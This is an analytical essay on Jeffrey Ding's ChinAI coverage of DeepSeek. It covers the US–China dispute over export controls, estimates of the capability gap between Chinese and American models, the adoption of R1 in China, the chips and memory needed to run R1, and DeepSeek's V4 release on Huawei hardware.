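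The discussion also qualifies the claim that American laboratories could simply adopt DeepSeek's methods. A technique that saves computing on 2,000 chips may not work well on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more. Some of DeepSeek's efficiency techniques may have been less useful to companies with huge clusters, which slightly supports Brookings's position.

The second reading came from an editorial in the Beijing Cultural Review, a magazine that Ding described as an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals. ChinAI's readers chose the editorial for issue #308, in April 2025, by the largest margin of any vote so far. Marianne Lu, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, translated and analysed it in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI*.

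The editorial contrasted two paths for AI. On the American path, monopolistic technology companies played up rivalry with China, pushed for export controls and deployed AI with little regard for society. The editorial argued that DeepSeek had shown that innovation did not depend on the amount of capital, and that its models were already spreading into schools, hospitals and factories because anyone could run them cheaply and locally. It also raised concerns about AI's effects on work and social bonds, but expressed confidence that "collective action under socialism" would protect them.

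Participants in the closed-door session would have disputed the point about capital. They argued that heavy spending by pioneers lets others follow cheaply, and that without it the next advance might not come. The socialist label also fits DeepSeek poorly, since a hedge fund paid for it and the participants half-seriously described quantitative trading as its business model. Ding found some of the editorial's comparisons too crude. The session is a better guide than the editorial to how DeepSeek caught up, but the editorial is evidence of what the company had come to represent in China within three months.

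### The dispute in 2026

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, which again described two worlds. In one, the United States tightens the controls and stops what the paper calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models. Democracies might then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States does nothing and China catches up or takes the lead.

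The paper had better evidence about chips than Amodei had in 2025. It cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also addressed Ding's worry about a Chinese chip industry by noting that Beijing had started its big subsidy programmes years before the controls and its chipmakers still lagged. But Ding's worry was about the 2030s, and the projections stop at 2027, so they can't settle it.

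Another study in the paper estimated that, under stricter rules, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. This estimate and the January 2025 guess that a follower needs a tenth of the pioneer's computing power are both rough, but together they suggest that Chinese laboratories could keep following at a distance even under strict controls, though they would find it very hard to lead.

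The paper is less convincing on results. It credits the controls with America's lead and blames loopholes and distillation for how small the lead is. By this reasoning, no lead would be small enough to count against the controls, because a small lead would only show that they need tightening.

Ding replied about two weeks later in issue #360, comparing Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and disputing seven of its assumptions. He asked why the date for transformative AI had moved from 2026 to 2028. The question is slightly unfair, because the paper expects it "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier forecast.

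His argument about diffusion was stronger. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military capability in weeks, but Ding's research had found that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cited an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around directing agents. A whole army or economy would need far longer to make such changes.

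Anthropic had a good counterexample in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had given to selected partners in April. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A browser maker can benefit from such a model without economy-wide changes, and so could a team of hackers. Ding's historical cases are stronger evidence about broad productivity than about narrow tasks that a few experts can do with one powerful system. A reader commented under the issue that Ding had also too quickly dismissed the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself.

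Ding also doubted that China would turn equal models into greater power. It has strong cloud companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, parity in models is less dangerous than Anthropic thinks. He accepted that the export controls might still do more good than harm, and asked Anthropic to acknowledge that they would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety.

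Supporters of the controls had meanwhile settled on a more modest aim. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) wrote that the controls were meant to slow China's progress at the frontier, not end it. By May 2026 the debate was about how long the controls could delay China, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026).

### How far behind

The participants in the closed-door session put the capability gap at 3 to 9 months, whereas outsiders had assumed two years. Amodei similarly compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. Epoch AI later measured the gap with an index that combines results from many tests into one score. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

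In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 explains that estimates of China's lag in months depend on how a Chinese model's score is matched to American ones, a choice readers rarely see. If American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in August, the Chinese model is seven months behind the January model and three months behind the May model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in March, which gives a lag of five months.

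Percentages can mislead in a different way, because a small difference in scores may still take months to close. Caixin Global reported in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A single release can also change such a figure suddenly, as o1-preview did on SuperCLUE's test in 2024.

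The latest estimate for China comes from a US government evaluation in May 2026, which put the lag at about eight months. It tested a DeepSeek model partly on private tasks, where the model did worse against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than on public ones. Keeping the tasks private stops developers from training for them, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. One participant in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* said they would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

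*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 29 May 2026) used Epoch AI's index to compare the best open-weight models, whatever their country, with the best closed ones. The open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The gap should widen if the controls were starting to take effect as Heim and Huang expected, but one extra month is too little to tell whether they were.

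## February and March 2025: who could run DeepSeek, and on what chips

By February 2025 anyone could download R1, but running it well for thousands of customers was much harder. Four of the seven issues of ChinAI between 10 February and 24 March dealt with this problem, covering how heavily Chinese companies used language models, how well outside companies hosted R1, and which chips could run it.

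### A billion tokens a day

Issue #299 featured Lily Li's translation of *In the Age of AI Don't Look for Unicorns* (2025), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. QbitAI proposed judging a company's adoption of AI by how many tokens it uses, with 1 billion a day as the "beginner-level". At about 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, 1 billion tokens is more than 1.6 billion characters, or about 2,000 copies of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. At 1,000 tokens per exchange with a user, it is a million exchanges.

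QbitAI counted at least 200 Chinese companies above the threshold in the second half of 2024, in fields such as education, games, companionship and business services. It estimated some companies' use from their user numbers. The homework app Question.AI had nearly 600,000 daily users, who averaged three rounds of about 500 tokens each:

600,000 × 3 × 500 = 900 million tokens a day

QbitAI also put Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with AI characters, above a billion tokens a day. But its 100,000 daily users each wrote about 4,000 characters and received 8,000 to 12,000, which comes to between 720 and 960 million tokens. The total could be far above a billion if it includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually processes again before each reply, because these users averaged more than 120 rounds a day.

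A bigger flaw for Ding's purposes is that the measure rewards heavy use by a few companies. A thousand factories using 10 million tokens a day each would not be counted, though on his theory they would matter more than another popular chat app. A company could also raise its total by switching to a reasoning model, which produces far more tokens per answer. QbitAI's article came out two days after R1 and used data from 2024, so it describes the situation before the DeepSeek moment.

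### One model on 18 platforms

Companies other than DeepSeek soon began hosting R1 for their own users. SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing team, compared R1's stability on 18 of these third-party platforms through their websites. Ding published a translation of the comparison in issue #301 on 24 February. Finadium's *DeepSeek-R1 stability on 3rd party platforms* reports that foreign platforms such as Perplexity, together.ai and Poe did better than the Chinese platforms SiliconFlow (pro edition) and Luchen Tech Cloud.

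DeepSeek published a single set of weights for the full model, so differences between hosts mostly come from how they run it. A host may have too few chips for its users, cut off long answers or store the weights less precisely to save memory. A poor host affects reasoning models more than most, because an interruption during their long reasoning can leave the user without an answer.

Ding thought the result supported his focus on diffusion, a point he was "starting to get tired of repeating". He did not think it very provocative to suggest that the American AI industry could gain more from R1 than the Chinese one. The test gives this some support, particularly because a Chinese team ran it. But SuperCLUE tested only a few websites, a small part of either economy, and did so about a month after R1's release, when hosts had had little time to prepare. Foreign hosts could also buy better chips,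 so the gap may reflect export controls as much as Chinese companies' skill at deployment.

### Fitting R1 into memory

On 10 March Ding asked in the title of issue #303 whether Chinese chips could "even run DeepSeek". The answer depended on the version. In early February nearly 20 Chinese chip companies had announced support for the distilled versions, the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The article Ding translated, *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"* (Bao, 2025), reports that half a month later only a few companies, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlun Chip, had announced support for the full-parameter version.

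Memory explains much of the difference. The table shows how much memory the parameters alone take up and how many 96 GB chips they would fill.

| Version | At one byte each | At two bytes each | Chips needed at two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, 671 billion | 671 GB | 1,342 GB | 14 |
| Distilled, 70 billion | 70 GB | 140 GB | 2 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 GB | 64 GB | 1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 7 GB | 14 GB | 1 |

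A server with eight such chips has 768 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, the full version just fits, leaving 97 GB for the intermediate results of every user's conversation. At two bytes per parameter, it needs a second server.

DeepSeek trained its models largely in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte. Nvidia's chips had supported FP8 since the H100 of 2022, but Chinese AI chips did not, even those launched in 2024. Their makers could convert the parameters to FP16, which takes two bytes, or to Int8, which stores whole numbers in one. The leading Chinese companies were using four servers for FP16 and two for Int8. Both are twice the minimum, perhaps because their chips had less than 96 GB of memory or because the companies wanted more room for conversations.

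When R1 runs on several servers, the experts that process a token may be on different machines, and the choice of experts changes from token to token, so data must keep crossing the network. An engineer whom Bao calls Jack said that Chinese chipmakers had no equivalent of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and that the alternatives caused long delays. He thought companies without experience of large models might see "no end in sight" to the work.

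The leading Chinese companies had reached only 10 tokens a second with the full version. Comfortable reading requires about 20 tokens a second. The companies were aiming for 25, about a quarter of the H100's performance. Speed matters even more when a model reasons before it answers. If R1 writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits five minutes at 10 tokens a second, two minutes at 25 and half a minute at 100.

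The distilled versions were easy to run by comparison, and some companies got them working within hours. Companies could therefore easily announce "DeepSeek support" that meant very little. Moore Threads, for instance, advertised "excellent" performance based on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model and published no figures, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Moore Threads GPUs allegedly show 'excellent' inference performance with DeepSeek models*.

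Bao's engineers all spoke under pseudonyms, and at least some worked for chip companies, so their judgements of rivals deserve some caution. They disagreed about how much the full version mattered. One, Bo Lin, believed the distilled versions could meet ordinary users' chat needs and were important for spreading AI. If he was right, weak chips hindered the spread of AI less than the full version's speeds suggest.

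### The rush for the H20

Companies that wanted to run the full version looked to the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market to comply with the export controls. Chinese companies had once neglected it, but Tencent had recently ordered 100,000 to 200,000 of the chips, according to ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, issue #305 of 24 March. The issue translated another QbitAI article, which put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's but described it as "more than enough for inference".

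The H20 has an advantage in running R1 for a single user because its memory is fast, and memory speed is the limit. To write one token, R1 uses 37 billion parameters, or 37 GB at one byte each, and does roughly two operations per parameter. At 25 tokens a second, the chips must read 925 GB from memory every second but do fewer than 2 trillion operations, while a modern AI chip can do more than a hundred trillion a second. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because it can then use each parameter several times after reading it once.

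Software was probably another attraction of Nvidia's H20s. Chinese chips still lagged behind Nvidia's in supporting open-source models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek Chatbot*, so H20 buyers had less work to do before using them.

QbitAI relied heavily on Yao Xin, the chief executive of PPIO, a company that runs AI models at more than 3,900 computing sites across China. Yao expected many kinds of inference chips to flourish and Nvidia's monopoly to weaken. He cited a test by DeepSeek's researchers in which Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of the H100's inference performance.

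Ding warned about these claims because Yao had a commercial interest in a future where inference runs on scattered sites with many kinds of chips, and because some comparisons between Chinese and Nvidia chips didn't specify whether they used the full-parameter model or a distilled version.

The second warning matters a lot for the 60% figure. Bao's companies were hoping for a quarter of the H100's performance on the full version. Both numbers could be right if the tests used different models or chips, but a buyer would need to know which test was closer to their own use. The figures for the H20 and the Ascend can't be compared directly either. If both described inference, the Ascend would be six times as good as the H20, and Tencent's huge order would be hard to explain without a severe shortage of Ascends. The H20's "tenth" more likely refers to raw computing power.

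Ding also concluded from the article that AI in the inference era was "not a race to trillion-dollar clusters". This is reasonable for serving users, since different sites can serve different people. PPIO was already processing more than 130 billion tokens a day. But a site that runs the full version still needs enough memory to hold all of it, or a very fast connection to wherever the rest is held.

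### Ding's view that March

Ding's annual review, issue #304 on 17 March, included reflections on US AI strategy in Trump's second term. At the end of the month, he linked to interviews with the Sinica Podcast and CSIS's ChinaPower podcast about competition between the United States and China in AI.

R1 added to China's record of invention, which Ding already rated highly, but it did not show how many ordinary businesses could use such a model. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he had named regulation and the shortage of skilled people among the obstacles.

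In #305 he recommended a study of European countries that is relevant to that shortage. It found that higher levels of human capital, roughly the skills and education of the workforce, were associated with more AI adoption ten years later and explained up to half of the differences between countries and industries. A free model doesn't supply those skills, but the study shows only a correlation and covers a period when using AI usually took more expertise than using a chatbot does.

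### Did cheap models speed up adoption?

The best argument against Ding is that R1 changed the conditions behind his forecast. A company no longer had to train a model or pay for a licence, and could keep its data on its own machines. If AI becomes easy enough to use, it may spread as mobile payments did, despite the shortage of engineers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credited DeepSeek's breakthrough with accelerating AI adoption in China. *AI juggernaut* cites Gartner surveys in which the share of companies in Greater China using generative AI rose from about 8% to 43% in less than a year. But a company can count as a user in such a survey without changing much about how it works.

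China's total daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion by mid-2025, according to official figures reported in TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported an official figure of 140 trillion by the spring of 2026.

Much of this growth came before R1, however. QbitAI's article reported that ByteDance's Doubao models alone were processing over 4 trillion tokens a day in December 2024, and Baidu's more than 1 trillion that August. If these figures are comparable with the official ones, the growth looks like this:

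- During 2024: from 0.1 trillion to at least 5 trillion, or at least fiftyfold, which averages about sevenfold per half-year
- First half of 2025: from at least 5 trillion to about 30 trillion, or at most about sixfold

Total use grew very quickly after R1, but apparently no faster than before. DeepSeek may still have kept the growth going, since a growth rate is harder to sustain as total use gets larger. The totals alone are weak evidence that open weights caused a new surge.

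Ding returned to the question in July 2025 in ChinAI #321, *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. A Chinese think tank had boasted that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. Ding pointed out that state-owned companies and local governments typically did this by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server sold with the model already installed. He translated Zhao (2025), *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, a report on the market for these servers.

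Business had been excellent at first. Some leading vendors sold close to 10 billion yuan's worth in half a year, and the price of a machine with H20 chips rose from 1.3 million to about 1.5 million yuan in two months. Then demand fell, and one salesperson went from hundreds of enquiries a day to little more than ten. Only one of the vendors Zhao asked had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines.

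Ding gave three reasons:

- Vendors announced that an application worked with their machine before they had adapted it, typically about a month before.
- Customers struggled to combine the model with their own data. Small hospitals often had outdated computer systems, while machines in large ones might not support enough users at once.
- Many early buyers wanted to be able to say they had DeepSeek, and paid little attention to whether it would earn back its cost.

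One server dealer had sold 20 or 30 machines and knew of one in real use. A foreign trade company with hundreds of shops had installed its own model on an H20 machine to answer customers. An employee who used to manage one or two shops could now manage four or five, and the company expected to recover its costs the following year. Ding's theory is about this kind of adoption, which required a suitable task, a large business and a model adapted to it.

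Zhao's report is good evidence against the press releases, but the title of #321 goes further than the report supports. A customer who bought a server in March may not need another by July, so the lack of repeat sales is weaker evidence than usage records would be. All-in-one machines are also only one way to use AI. Zhao's market doesn't include private companies that pay ByteDance for tokens, and the national totals suggest that this kind of use was growing fast.

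Customers' budgets had fallen to about 200,000 to 400,000 yuan, and more customers wanted models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. That helped Chinese chipmakers, whose cheaper products could run these smaller models. But Zhao found that a 70-billion-parameter model could handle a small demonstration of an AI agent and then struggle in regular use. Bo Lin's confidence in distilled versions is therefore better justified for chat than for more complex work.

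### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with "full support" from Huawei's chips, as Gordon reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with 'full support'* (2026). Ding covered the release on 27 April in issue #356, "DeepSeek as Road Builder". He included a table of different companies' methods for saving computing power and memory on long texts, and linked to an article titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". Three weeks later he wrote about DeepSeek again in issue #359, "DeepSeek's 'Huawei-like' Mission in AI".

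V4 is clear progress since Bao's report, when Chinese chipmakers were struggling to run a finished DeepSeek model at reading speed. DeepSeek now says that V4 can use Huawei's chips for inference, according to World Trade Scanner's *Huawei in AI Partnership with DeepSeek*. The chips' role in training is less clear, because Huawei didn't specify which stage of V4's training had used them, and the first stage takes far more computing power than the later ones, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains. The Ascend 910C still had no native support for FP8.

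Quantity was a problem too. Tech Buzz China cites a leaked transcript in which Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That four-to-one ratio is close to the threefold difference in computing power between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200 in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. According to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Beijing was offering data centres energy subsidies to use Chinese chips, though the chips were "neither as good nor as plentiful" as Western ones.

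V4's developers put it 3 to 6 months behind the best models, but ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) argued that V4 might not need to win on performance to change the rivalry. That fits Ding's theory, but wide use of V4 would still require enough chips and people who can adapt the model to their companies' work.
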